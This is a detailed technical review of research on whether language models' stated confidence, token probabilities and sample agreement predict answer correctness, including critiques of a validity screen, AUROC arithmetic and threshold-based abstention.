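A software default also distorted the results for another model. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. A program extracted the number from each response by looking first for "Confidence:" followed by a number, then for any whole number up to 100. If it found neither, it entered 50.

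The program entered 50 in 985 cases. Of these, 980 were responses from GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and they made up 65% of that model's responses. The first version of the study treated these values as real and reported an AUROC of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B, which Cacioli interpreted as a distinct kind of failure. GPT-oss-20B, about a sixth of the size, did much better, and Cacioli concluded that the training recipe mattered more than scale. The second version excludes the default values and withdraws both claims. On the 518 remaining responses, GPT-oss-120B has an AUROC of 0.800.

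The defaults could hide so much discrimination because they were common and almost unrelated to correctness. The model was right on 90.0% of the questions with a default and 89.6% of the others. Only about 12% of the pairs of a correct and a wrong answer had genuine confidence values for both, and those pairs had an average score of 0.80. The other 88% should average about 0.5, because two defaults tie, and when only one answer has a default, the other usually ranks higher whether it is right or wrong. The overall average is then 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.5, or about 0.54, close to the 0.530 in the first version.

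Defaults can therefore bias AUROC toward different values. GPT-oss-120B's defaults were spread evenly over right and wrong answers, which pulled its AUROC toward 0.5. R1's defaults all had the highest confidence and all counted as errors, which pulled its AUROC toward 0.

Finding the defaults was fairly easy because GPT-oss-120B never stated a confidence of 50 itself. If the program had entered 95, a value that models often state, the defaults would have been much harder to tell apart from real answers without the raw responses. Cacioli now recommends that researchers report how often their software supplied a value and exclude those cases.

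Excluding the defaults leaves 518 responses, which aren't a random sample because the share of defaults ranged from 59% on natural science to 74% on factual questions. The 0.800 is good evidence that the model's stated confidence can be informative, but the value for all 1,500 questions may be different.

### Results on the 452 two-choice questions

The November analysis of the battery leaves out the sixth track because of the declines and because string matching had marked many correct free-text answers as wrong. On the other five tracks, Cacioli found that 15 of the 20 models were more likely to withdraw wrong answers than correct ones. Six of them are listed below. The AUROC and gain are calculated from Cacioli's KEEP and WITHDRAW counts and do not use the bets.

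| Model | Errors | Accuracy | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Coverage | AUROC | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 89.6% | 80.7% | 40.4% | 76.5% | 0.70 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 85.6% | 71.1% | 44.6% | 67.3% | 0.63 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 138 | 69.5% | 70.1% | 59.4% | 66.8% | 0.55 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 93.8% | 87.5% | 60.7% | 85.8% | 0.63 | 1.8 |
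| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 92.9% | 96.7% | 71.9% | 94.9% | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 93.4% | 100% | 90.0% | 99.3% | 0.55 | 0.6 |

Haiku has the strongest signal in the table. Withdrawing answers cuts its error rate from 10.4% to 5.5%, but removes 78 correct answers along with 28 wrong ones.

Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.4 have almost the same AUROC, yet Gemma's gain is more than twice as large. This follows from the gain formula, since Gemma has lower accuracy and coverage.

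Sonnet 4.6 illustrates the accuracy-coverage curve of a two-valued signal. It withdrew 23 answers, 14 correct and nine wrong, which left it with 94.9% coverage and 94.6% selective accuracy. Restoring the withdrawn answers lowers accuracy to 92.9%. Discarding more answers would not raise accuracy on average, because all the kept answers have the same confidence. A system that wanted only 50% coverage would have to choose among them at random, and its expected accuracy would still be 94.6%. The largest expected gain over full coverage is therefore 1.7 points.

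Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew only three answers. All three were wrong, but that was too few withdrawals to help much. Cacioli originally classified the model as blanket confidence because it kept at least 95% of its answers. However, an accurate model should keep most of its answers, so a high KEEP rate alone does not show that the signal is uninformative.

The other five models show no clear signal, for different reasons.

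- Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 80B Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, each withdrew just one of their errors (out of 24 and 27). They kept about 96% of their errors, which looks like blanket confidence. Even if they had kept every correct answer, the gain would be only 0.2 points.
- Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano withdrew some answers, but without a detectable relation to correctness.
- DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers. This is blanket withdrawal, and the low coverage makes the signal nearly useless whether or not it has any discrimination.

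R1 and the two models that seem confident about everything all give informative confidence percentages on MMLU, so these results apply to this prompt and these questions, not to the models in general.

Two reasoning models ended up at opposite extremes. In April, Cacioli compared R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, and Qwen3 80B Thinking with its Instruct version, and attributed both patterns to training in step-by-step reasoning. The differences are large. On the 452 questions, V3.2 withdrew only 6.7% of its correct answers, and Qwen's Instruct version withdrew 12 of its 45 errors. But the models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training. Qwen's reasoning version made fewer errors, and it may have correctly answered the questions on which the Instruct version withdrew its errors. Checking this would require comparing the two versions' answers question by question.

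### Accuracy and discrimination across the models

Cacioli's April paper also gives a correlation of +0.16 between accuracy and sensitivity to errors, which suggests little relation in either direction. Yet Cacioli claimed that the two rankings were largely inverted, which might mean that developers were trading one for the other. Haiku fits this claim, ranking 13th for accuracy and second for sensitivity, but Gemma 3 27B had lower accuracy than Haiku (87.6%) and a much lower AUROC (0.54).

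The sensitivity ranking also depended on how the tracks were weighted. Cacioli calculated J separately on each of the first five tracks and averaged the results, which put Sonnet 4.6 first with 39 percentage points. The executive-function track, where Sonnet's J was 93 points, had one-fifth of the weight in that average. Sonnet answered 86 of that track's 88 questions correctly, so the 93-point figure rests on only two errors. When all 452 questions count equally, Sonnet's J is 25 points, behind at least four other models.

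### The validity screen

Cacioli used the battery to develop a screen for deciding whether a confidence signal is worth analysing. The idea comes from personality questionnaires such as the MMPI-3, which include scales to detect people who exaggerate their problems, play them down or give the same response throughout. Psychologists check those scales before interpreting the rest of the results.

The screen starts from four counts: correct answers kept, correct answers withdrawn, wrong answers kept and wrong answers withdrawn. It then puts the signal into one of three classes.

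- Invalid: the model keeps at least 95% of its errors (blanket confidence) or withdraws at least half of its correct answers (blanket withdrawal), and the confidence interval is narrow enough to support this.
- Indeterminate: one of these patterns seems to be present but the data can't establish it, often because there are too few errors, or the choices don't measurably track correctness.
- Valid: everything else.

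R1 is Invalid because of its withdrawals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 80B Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano are Indeterminate, and the other 15 models are Valid. A Valid result means only that the signal contains some information. Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both Valid, but Haiku gains 4.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gains 0.6.

The screen's main advantage over AUROC is that it distinguishes patterns with the same AUROC. Blanket confidence (answering nearly everything) and blanket withdrawal (answering almost nothing) both have an AUROC near 0.5. Someone who wants to fix the signal needs to know which pattern the model shows.

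The April version had four Invalid models instead of one. Besides R1, they were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 80B Thinking and Gemma 3 1B, all three of which should have been Indeterminate under the screen's own rules. Under those rules, a signal counted as blanket confidence only if the lower end of the interval for errors kept was above 0.90. In the worked example for Qwen, the lower end is 0.869, but the accompanying text describes it as above 0.90. Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 29 of 30 errors, which puts its lower end at about 0.83. Gemma 3 1B was classed as Invalid for slight inversion, but its interval included zero.

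### Simulated response patterns

To test the April rules, Cacioli simulated eight artificial ways of responding to the same 524 questions.

| Simulated pattern | Class |
|---|---|
| Always KEEP and BET | Invalid |
| Always WITHDRAW, never BET | Invalid |
| KEEP at random, 50% of the time | Invalid |
| KEEP at random, 80% of the time | Valid |
| KEEP every correct answer, WITHDRAW every wrong one | Valid |
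| KEEP 80% of correct answers, WITHDRAW 60% of wrong ones | Valid |
| WITHDRAW every correct answer, KEEP every wrong one | Invalid |
| The same, but always BET | Invalid |

Cacioli counted all eight as correctly classified. But the fourth pattern is clearly a failure, because it has no relation to correctness. It passed only because it was neither confident enough nor cautious enough to cross a threshold. The 50% pattern failed because it withdrew half of the correct answers, so a model that withdrew 40% of its answers at random would have passed too. Cacioli acknowledged that the 80% pattern carried no information and argued that readers would notice this from the correlation reported alongside the class. The current rules classify any signal that doesn't measurably track correctness as Indeterminate.

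In the simulations, blanket withdrawal was also mistaken for inversion. The April rules included an inversion index, which is the share of correct answers withdrawn minus the share of wrong answers withdrawn, or −J. A model that withdraws everything should score 0 on this index, but the results table gave it +1, the value for perfect inversion. The last pattern in the list, which Cacioli called "R1-like", was modelled on the result that turned out to be a scoring error.

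The newer simulations, with 40 or 150 errors, are more informative because they include signals that are only slightly useful or slightly inverted.

### Objections to the screen

In April, Cacioli cited as evidence for the screen that its classes explained 47% of the variation in AUROC between models. Much of this is arithmetic. For a keep-or-withdraw signal,

AUROC = 1 − (share of wrong answers kept + share of correct answers withdrawn) / 2.

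The screen also uses these two shares to classify a model. If a model keeps at least 95% of its errors, its AUROC can't be above 0.525. The April comparison used the four-level score, so the relation wasn't exact, but the KEEP or WITHDRAW choice largely determined that score. R1's false AUROC of 0.031 also lowered the average for the Invalid group.

Cacioli offered another test that was supposed to avoid the circularity. This was the correlation r between keeping an answer and its being correct. It averaged 0.18 for the models that passed and −0.20 for the Invalid ones. But for two-valued data, r also follows from the same shares, together with accuracy A and coverage k:

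r = J √[A(1 − A) / (k(1 − k))]

For Haiku on the 452 questions, the formula gives 0.29, which matches the published value. The Invalid group's average was negative entirely because of R1, which scored −0.80, while the other three models averaged about zero.

A fairer test would classify each model on one set of questions and measure its AUROC on another. The April work did a version of this by splitting the questions into random halves, and the classes still differed in AUROC. But R1's misrecorded declines were in both halves, so the test would have repeated the mistake. Unstable classes also limit any such test, since only six of the 20 models reliably kept their verdict when classified on half of the 452 questions.

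Resampling would not have exposed the scoring error either. In April, R1 was classed as Invalid in every random sample Cacioli drew, even with only 20 questions. Resampling can show how much a result varies with the choice of questions, but it reuses whatever the software recorded, including any errors. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched its original class in 83% of samples with 40 questions but only 53% of samples with 300, because more data brought it closer to a threshold.

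Cacioli also chose the rules using the same data that they classify. For example, the screen originally treated a model as suspect if at least 95% of its choices were the same. This would have flagged 11 of the 20 models, including six that otherwise looked fine, so Cacioli reduced it to a warning. The change makes sense, as Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates, but the 20 models can't independently test the revised screen. The older classification in the battery paper was even more sensitive to the choice of rules. Moving its thresholds by five percentage points changed the class of nine or ten models.

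Cacioli applied the April screen to another group's data, covering 11 models and ten benchmarks, and found one Invalid model. That test divided stated confidence percentages at the median, a method Cacioli has since dropped. The current rules still need to be tested on models and questions that were not used to choose them.

Cacioli is the sole author of all of this work. The papers are preprints, although the second version of the MMLU study includes changes Cacioli agreed to during peer review. Each model took the battery once, with one wording of the KEEP or WITHDRAW question, so it isn't known how much the results would change with another wording.

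R1's remaining results deserve particular caution. Cacioli recorded perfect accuracy for R1 on four of the five two-choice tracks, including six deliberately misleading questions on which 17 of the 20 models got none right. R1 may be that good at these tasks, but if the software also marked some of its wrong answers as correct, R1 made more than six errors, and both its J and the pattern in its bets could change.

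## Stated percentages and other signals compared

A keep-or-withdraw choice divides the answers at only one point. A confidence from 0 to 100 should allow many more, but models tend to use only the top of the scale, as Qwen3-32B did with its eight percentages on film reviews. Stated percentages often still rank answers, but in direct comparisons the model's token probabilities usually rank them better.

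### Percentages on MMLU

In the MMLU survey, Cacioli asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence in a fixed format, but did not ask for reasoning. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of questions. Even so, AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, with a mean of 0.697.

Stated percentages can rank answers even when they are high, because a ranking depends only on which answers get lower confidence than others. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives each answer one of three confidence values.

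| Confidence | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 30 |
| 95% | 250 | 40 |
| 85% | 50 | 30 |

The AUROC is 0.71, close to the survey's mean. How much abstention helps depends on the cut point.

| Cut point | Coverage | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 90 | 92% | 94% | 70% | 2.4 |
| 99 | 63% | 67% | 30% | 5.2 |
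| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

At a cut point of 50, the system keeps every answer, so the signal seems to show confidence in all of them, while at 100 it seems to show confidence in none. Both descriptions are correct for a system that uses that cut point, but neither describes how the signal ranks the answers.

Cacioli found the same pattern when applying the validity screen to the real percentages. At a cut point of 50, 24 of the 33 models were Invalid. At 90 and 95, 28 or 29 were Valid, and at 100 many failed again because most of their correct answers fell below the cut. With most of these models, a cut at 50 would remove almost no answers, though a developer might choose it because it seems to mean "more likely right than wrong".

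Gemma 3 12B shows the opposite problem. It is Valid at 95, yet its AUROC is 0.505, with a 95% interval of 0.473 to 0.534. Valid means only that the model was measurably more likely to give 95 or more to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. AUROC minus 0.5 is the average of Youden's J over all thresholds, so if that average is about zero, a positive J at 95 must be either tiny or offset by negative values at other thresholds. Testing six cut points also makes it more likely that an uninformative signal will pass at one of them by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the model also passed at 95 on a second sample of MMLU questions. Still, Cacioli recommends choosing one cut point in advance, preferably the one the system will use, and reporting AUROC separately.

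The second sample had 500 questions, only 71 of which were also in the first, and 20 of the models answered it. Their AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88, so the differences between models are fairly stable for this prompt. The screen gave the same verdict on both samples for 90% of the models at a cut point of 95, but for only 65% at 50. Few answers have a confidence below 50, so the verdict at that cut point depends on which questions are in the sample.

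Individual stated percentages are less stable than the answers. When Cacioli gave GLM-5, a model from Zhipu AI, the same 598 questions again three months later, it was right both times or wrong both times on 98.5% of them, but the correlation between the two sets of percentages was only 0.71.

AUROC also varied between model families. Anthropic's eight models averaged 0.777, while Google's five Gemma models averaged 0.573. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-oss models scored 0.793 and 0.800, well above GPT-5.4's 0.649.

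Within one model, the subject of the questions may matter as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied and professional questions and 0.485 on natural science. Cacioli chose it for having the widest spread, so the difference is probably exaggerated, and individual models' subject profiles were not reliable when calculated from random halves of the questions. The average over all 33 models is better evidence, and it was highest on applied questions (0.750) and lowest on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). A threshold that works on medical or legal questions therefore needs a separate test on mathematics.

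### Small models on TriviaQA

The ceiling is even more pronounced in small models. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Cacioli registered the predictions and decision rules before collecting the data. One prediction was that the models would, on average, give a confidence of 95 or more on over 60% of their answers. The actual average was 91.7%, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%.

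AUROC ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B. Cacioli attributes these values to the few answers with confidence below the ceiling of 95 to 100, which made up 3% to 13% of answers for six of the seven models. If a 70%-accurate model gives identical confidence to 97% of its answers, its AUROC can't exceed 0.55, even if the other 3% are all wrong. If it gives identical confidence to 87%, the limit is 0.72. The higher AUROCs therefore require either a larger group below the ceiling or useful differences among the values from 95 to 100.

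Withholding even a small group of low-confidence answers can be worthwhile. If the 3% are all wrong, removing them raises accuracy from 70% to 72.2% without losing a correct answer. But the system then has no way to choose among the remaining 97%.

The screen rated all seven models Invalid, but this verdict adds little to the percentages. The study used the earlier version of the screen, which had a cut point of 50 and rated any signal Invalid if more than 95% of its answers were on one side. In the November version, such an imbalance produces only a warning, so some of the verdicts might change. The study also cites the April validation as evidence that the screen worked, but Cacioli has since withdrawn that validation. The ceiling rates and AUROCs don't depend on the screen.

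The study also tested whether words would work better than numbers, using a second prompt that offered ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With this prompt, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, compared with between 59% and 76% with the numeric prompt. The other two mostly gave responses that the software couldn't read.

The wording of the prompt probably caused this, because its instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" came before the model had answered anything. Models may have replied with a category instead of an answer. The result is a good reason to check accuracy whenever a confidence prompt changes, but it doesn't show that small models can't use categories.

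Averaged over the seven models, confidence was higher on easier questions, with a correlation of 0.50. Cacioli takes this as evidence that the models have information about difficulty that their stated percentages mostly don't reflect. However, averaging also brings out small differences that are too noisy to use in any single model.

### How the prompt and task change the result

Much of this depends on how the prompt asks for confidence. For *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024), Daniel Yang, Yao-Hung Hubert Tsai and Makoto Yamada collected stated confidence from 11 models on ten benchmarks with 17 prompting methods. Cacioli reanalysed their data in November, replacing an April analysis whose results could not be reproduced from the released files.

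With the simplest prompt, 94 of the 110 combinations of model and benchmark were Invalid at a cut point of 50. About half were Valid at 90 and 95. AUROC averaged 0.607 but ranged from 0.43 to 0.89. Qwen1.5-7B was among the least informative models on every benchmark, with at most six distinct values and an AUROC that never exceeded 0.508.

Changing the prompting method moved the share of Invalid combinations at 90 from 19% to 60%, so a conclusion about a confidence signal applies to the prompt used to test it. This change is weaker evidence that prompting affects ranking, because a prompt that lowered every percentage by ten points would move many answers below 90 without changing their order. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently to the same prompts.

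Changing both the prompt and the questions can reverse the result for individual models. The table lists models whose results on the keep-or-withdraw battery were very different from their results on MMLU.

| Model | Verdict on the battery | AUROC of percentages on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Invalid (blanket withdrawal) | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Indeterminate | 0.765 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | Indeterminate | 0.745 |
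| Gemma 3 27B | Valid | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Valid | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Valid | 0.498 |

A developer who relied on the battery to choose a model would reject R1, which gives a useful signal, and accept Gemma 3 12B, whose percentages are almost useless.

Across the 20 models that took both tests, Cacioli found a rank correlation of −0.07 between AUROC on MMLU and how well the KEEP or WITHDRAW choice tracked correctness. With so few models, the 95% interval is roughly −0.5 to 0.4, so a moderate relation remains possible. The battery results are also noisy because many models made few errors, which would weaken any correlation. Because the two tests used different questions, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the response format.

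### Token probabilities

Token probabilities don't depend on which number a model writes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared these probabilities with stated confidence in four models. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options. For token probability, they used the probability of the chosen option, adjusted by temperature scaling. For stated confidence, they showed the model its answer in a separate step and asked it to rate its confidence on a scale of ten categories. This order avoids the problem with the TriviaQA prompt, because the model has already answered when it gives the rating.

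| Model | AUROC, stated rating | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Token probability was better in all four models, by 0.10 to 0.20. The models answered between 55% and 68% of the questions correctly, so each comparison includes more than 300 errors, and gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

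Kumaran and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.90 for token probability on the 1,000 other questions they used for temperature scaling. These questions come from the same dataset, and the difference from 0.63 to 0.75 is far too large for sampling error, so the two sets of figures may not measure quite the same thing. The lower figures are the right comparison for the stated ratings because both are computed on the same answers.

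Part of the gap could come from the ten categories, which create many ties. But *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026), a study of models that operate software tools, found a similar gap with a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3-32B judged whether another model's action was correct, once by stating a percentage and once through its probability of answering "yes". The prompts were essentially the same, but the probability had a higher AUROC than the stated percentage, by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets and by 0.02 on the other.

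Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model loses information when it turns its uncertainty into a written number. This fits both comparisons, but sometimes there may be little more information to recover. Kumaran and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict correctness from Gemma 3 27B's internal activity just before the answer. Its best AUROC was 0.59, about the same as for token probability. A more complex classifier might do better.

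The correlation between the two signals was only 0.32 to 0.43 in the four models, so combining them might work better than using either alone. A low correlation doesn't guarantee this, since the differences between them could be mostly noise.

Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, so Zhao and colleagues used a second, open-weight model to score the first model's actions. One of their scores compares the probability of the values in a software command with and without the user's request. If the request makes a value much more probable, the value is more likely to be what the user asked for.

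On a set of tool-use tasks, this score had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 for three models. The models' own stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 for two of them and 0.65 for the third. On 139 difficult programming solutions, a large second model's yes-or-no judgment had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the first model's stated confidence. But on database queries the second model scored 0.733 and the first model's stated confidence 0.715, a difference that chance could explain. Zhao and colleagues also don't name the models they tested, so nobody can compare these results with other findings on the same models.

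### Agreement among samples

Measuring agreement among samples doesn't require token probabilities, but it does require several extra answers and works only if the answers vary. Zhao and colleagues asked five models for the same tool command five times. Two of the models gave the identical command 94% to 96% of the time, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62 for them. The AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81 for two models whose commands varied more. Across the five models, the AUROC had a correlation of −0.96 with how often the samples were unanimous.

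The correlation rests on only five points, but it has a simple explanation. All unanimous answers have the same confidence, so agreement can't rank them. If the samples disagree on only 5% of the questions, agreement can flag only those questions as doubtful. For a model that is wrong on 20% of the questions, the AUROC can then be at most about 0.63. On the questions where all five samples agreed, a score based on a second model's token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.72.

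For a more accurate model, a few disagreements can be enough to give a high AUROC. If the model is wrong on only 5% of the questions and those are exactly the ones where its samples disagree, the AUROC is 1. In Sethi's test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two disagreements gave an AUROC of 0.75 because they covered half of the model's errors. The AUROC therefore depends on the share of errors on which the samples disagree. Raising the sampling temperature produces more disagreement, but this helps only if the answers vary more on questions the model gets wrong.

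### Does discrimination improve with accuracy?

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gave some reason to expect that confidence signals would improve along with the models. The study tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets with two prompt wordings, using the probability of the answer letter as the confidence signal. AUROC rose from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, which was 29% accurate, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, which was 87% accurate. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, but calibration showed no such trend.

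There were exceptions to the trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model SOLAR 10.7B both had an accuracy of about 67%, but their AUROCs were 0.757 and 0.599, respectively. When the software couldn't find an answer in a response, it marked the response wrong and recorded a confidence of zero, which makes confidence look more informative than it is. This mainly affected the weakest models, so it probably made the trend look weaker.

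Plaut and colleagues suggested that discrimination would keep improving as models became more capable. Only GPT-4 Turbo had an accuracy above 80%, so their data provide little evidence about models that are right 90% or 95% of the time.

Newer results give this prediction some support. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured token probabilities in five open models on seven tasks. For open-ended questions, they used the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Across the models, average accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% and average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810. The two averages correlate at 0.79, but with five models this is weak evidence.

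Comparing models within a family removes some differences other than size. The study includes a smaller and a larger model from both Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which gives 14 comparisons on individual tasks. The larger model was more accurate in 13 of them, and of those 13, its AUROC was higher in nine and lower in four. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the larger model was more accurate in both families, but its AUROC was about 0.04 lower. Upgrading to a larger model often improves both accuracy and AUROC, but not always.

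Among the most accurate models in Cacioli's MMLU survey, the relation between accuracy and AUROC is less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were both 95.1% accurate, but Opus had an AUROC of 0.806 and no Gemini model exceeded 0.765. Differences in AUROC between subjects don't follow accuracy either. Applied questions had the lowest average accuracy (82.8%) and the highest AUROC. The survey measured confidence as stated percentages, so its results don't directly test a claim about token probabilities.

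A newer model's AUROC can also rise for different reasons. Cacioli took questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 and examined the newer model's responses to them.

| Older and newer model | AUROC | Questions | Newer model correct | Change in confidence if still wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
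| Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |

Gemma improved mostly by answering these questions correctly. Where Gemma 4 was still wrong, it was nearly as confident as before. Its average confidence was 90.8 on the 32 questions it newly got wrong. A user would see fewer errors, but the remaining ones would be hard to catch.

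Opus 4.5, by contrast, became less confident on the errors that remained. Its confidence also fell by about eight points on the errors it corrected, so it seems to have become less confident on these difficult questions whether or not its new answers were right. This still helps abstention, because a high share of the answers to these questions are wrong. From Opus 4.5 to 4.7, accuracy increased but AUROC did not.

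### What could cause the differences

Surveys of finished models can't show whether step-by-step reasoning, size or a particular training method makes a model's confidence more or less informative. Models from different companies differ in size, training data and later training all at once, and even two models from the same line usually differ in more than one respect.

Errors in the answer key make it even harder to compare weak and strong models. If 1% of each model's MMLU answers were correct but marked wrong, these false errors would make up about a fifth of Opus 4.6's scored errors. By the earlier formula for false errors, its true AUROC would then be about 0.88, not 0.81. The same 1% would hardly affect Gemma 3 1B, which got 61% of the questions wrong. Answer-key errors could therefore partly explain an apparent plateau among the best models, such as the one after Opus 4.5.

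An experiment by Xie and colleagues gives better evidence because it changed only the training method. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same questions with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034. The other two methods, a form of reinforcement learning and training on pairs of better and worse answers, made confidence less reliable.

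Their explanation is that supervised training teaches a model to match its probabilities to how often each answer occurs, while the other methods reward it for pushing the probability of a favoured answer toward 100%. This explains poor calibration better than poor discrimination, because raising all the probabilities need not change their order. The training questions came from the same seven tasks as the test, and the experiment used a single small model, so the improvement might be smaller on unfamiliar questions or in a model that already makes few errors.

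## Tests of abstention at a chosen error rate

AUROC and the area measures average over all thresholds, but anyone deploying selective prediction has to pick one, and a signal that scores well on average can still fail at that threshold.

### When abstaining pays

The weak but useful signal in the earlier table of four cases withholds 10% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. If a model gets 40 of 500 questions wrong, that means withholding 46 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Withholding 56 answers at random would catch about 4.5 errors, so the signal catches more than twice as many.

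Suppose each error carries a penalty *e* and each abstention a penalty *a*, whether or not the withheld answer was correct. Withholding the 56 answers adds 56*a* and removes 10*e*, so it reduces the total penalty only if *e* is more than 5.6 times *a*.

There is an upper limit too, because if errors are bad enough, the system should answer nothing. The 444 kept answers include 30 errors, so withholding all 444 as well is better once an error is more than 14.8 times as bad as an abstention. The signal is therefore worth using only when this ratio is between 5.6 and 14.8. For an uninformative signal on this model, both limits are 12.5, so answering everything or answering nothing is always at least as good as using the signal.

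The lower limit is also uncertain, since it depends on 10 withdrawn errors out of 40. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of errors withdrawn runs from 14% to 40%. Even if the 10% withdrawal rate for correct answers is exact, the break-even ratio could be from 3.9 to 9.1.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (2026) that any single score over all questions implicitly sets how much an error counts relative to an abstention. Overall accuracy treats an abstention as an error, and the share of questions answered wrongly treats it as a correct answer. Accuracy minus that share puts an abstention halfway between the two, so an error is penalized exactly twice as much as an abstention. When the system in the example abstains, this last score falls from 420 points to 384. The share of questions answered wrongly improves from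 8% to 6%, but withholding the same number of answers at random would also improve it, to 7.1%.

### Tuning a threshold to a target

Users who can't put numbers on these costs can set a maximum error rate instead. The simplest procedure uses a set of graded answers, called calibration data, to find the lowest confidence threshold at which the error rate among the kept answers doesn't exceed that maximum. The system then applies the threshold to new questions.

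In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (March 2026), Edward Phillips and colleagues at Oxford measured how much the error rate on new questions differed from the target. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B on three sets of 1,000 questions each: trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medical exams (MedicalQA). For each model and question set, they used 700 answers for training, 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. A language model graded the answers.

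The study's main confidence signal was semantic entropy. The model answers the same question ten times, a second model groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. It is zero if all ten mean the same thing. The study also tested token probability and a less computationally demanding method that predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal activity. It then added a correctness probe to each of these signals. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the internal activity just before the answer to predict whether the answer will be correct. Unlike semantic entropy, it needs graded answers for training.

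Semantic entropy can have an acceptable AUROC but fail at low target error rates, because many answers tie at zero. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. All ten samples agree on 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so these 70 answers have zero entropy, and every other answer has the same higher entropy. The AUROC is 0.76, but keeping only the zero-entropy answers still leaves 10 errors among 70, an error rate of 14%. Meeting a 5% target would require withholding every answer.

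Phillips and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen's answers to TriviaQA, where many correct and wrong answers had zero entropy but different probe scores. With Ministral on BioASQ, the entropy-based signals could not get the error rate below 15% without withholding nearly every answer. When the target was strict, the actual error rate stayed well above it, and adding the probe brought the two closer.

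The benefit varied a lot between models and question sets. The table shows the average gap between the target and the actual error rate for targets from 5% to 30%.

| Model and questions | AUROC, entropy | Gap, entropy (points) | AUROC, entropy and probe | Gap, entropy and probe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.752 | 21.5 | 0.785 | 5.7 |
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | 0.811 | 7.1 | 0.791 | 6.1 |
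| Qwen3 4B, BioASQ | 0.717 | 19.7 | 0.722 | 38.9 |
| Ministral 8B, MedicalQA | 0.772 | 19.6 | 0.628 | 53.2 |

Gemma's result on TriviaQA is the clearest case for looking beyond AUROC. The probe alone had the same AUROC as semantic entropy, 0.752, but a smaller gap, 7.4 points. However, the gap for semantic entropy had a standard deviation of 14.9 points across resamples of the data, so the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

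Adding the probe reduced the gap in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set for the two signals that need less compute, but in only 5 of 12 for semantic entropy, the best of the three. The paper's conclusion that adding the probe generally helps is therefore true only for the first two signals.

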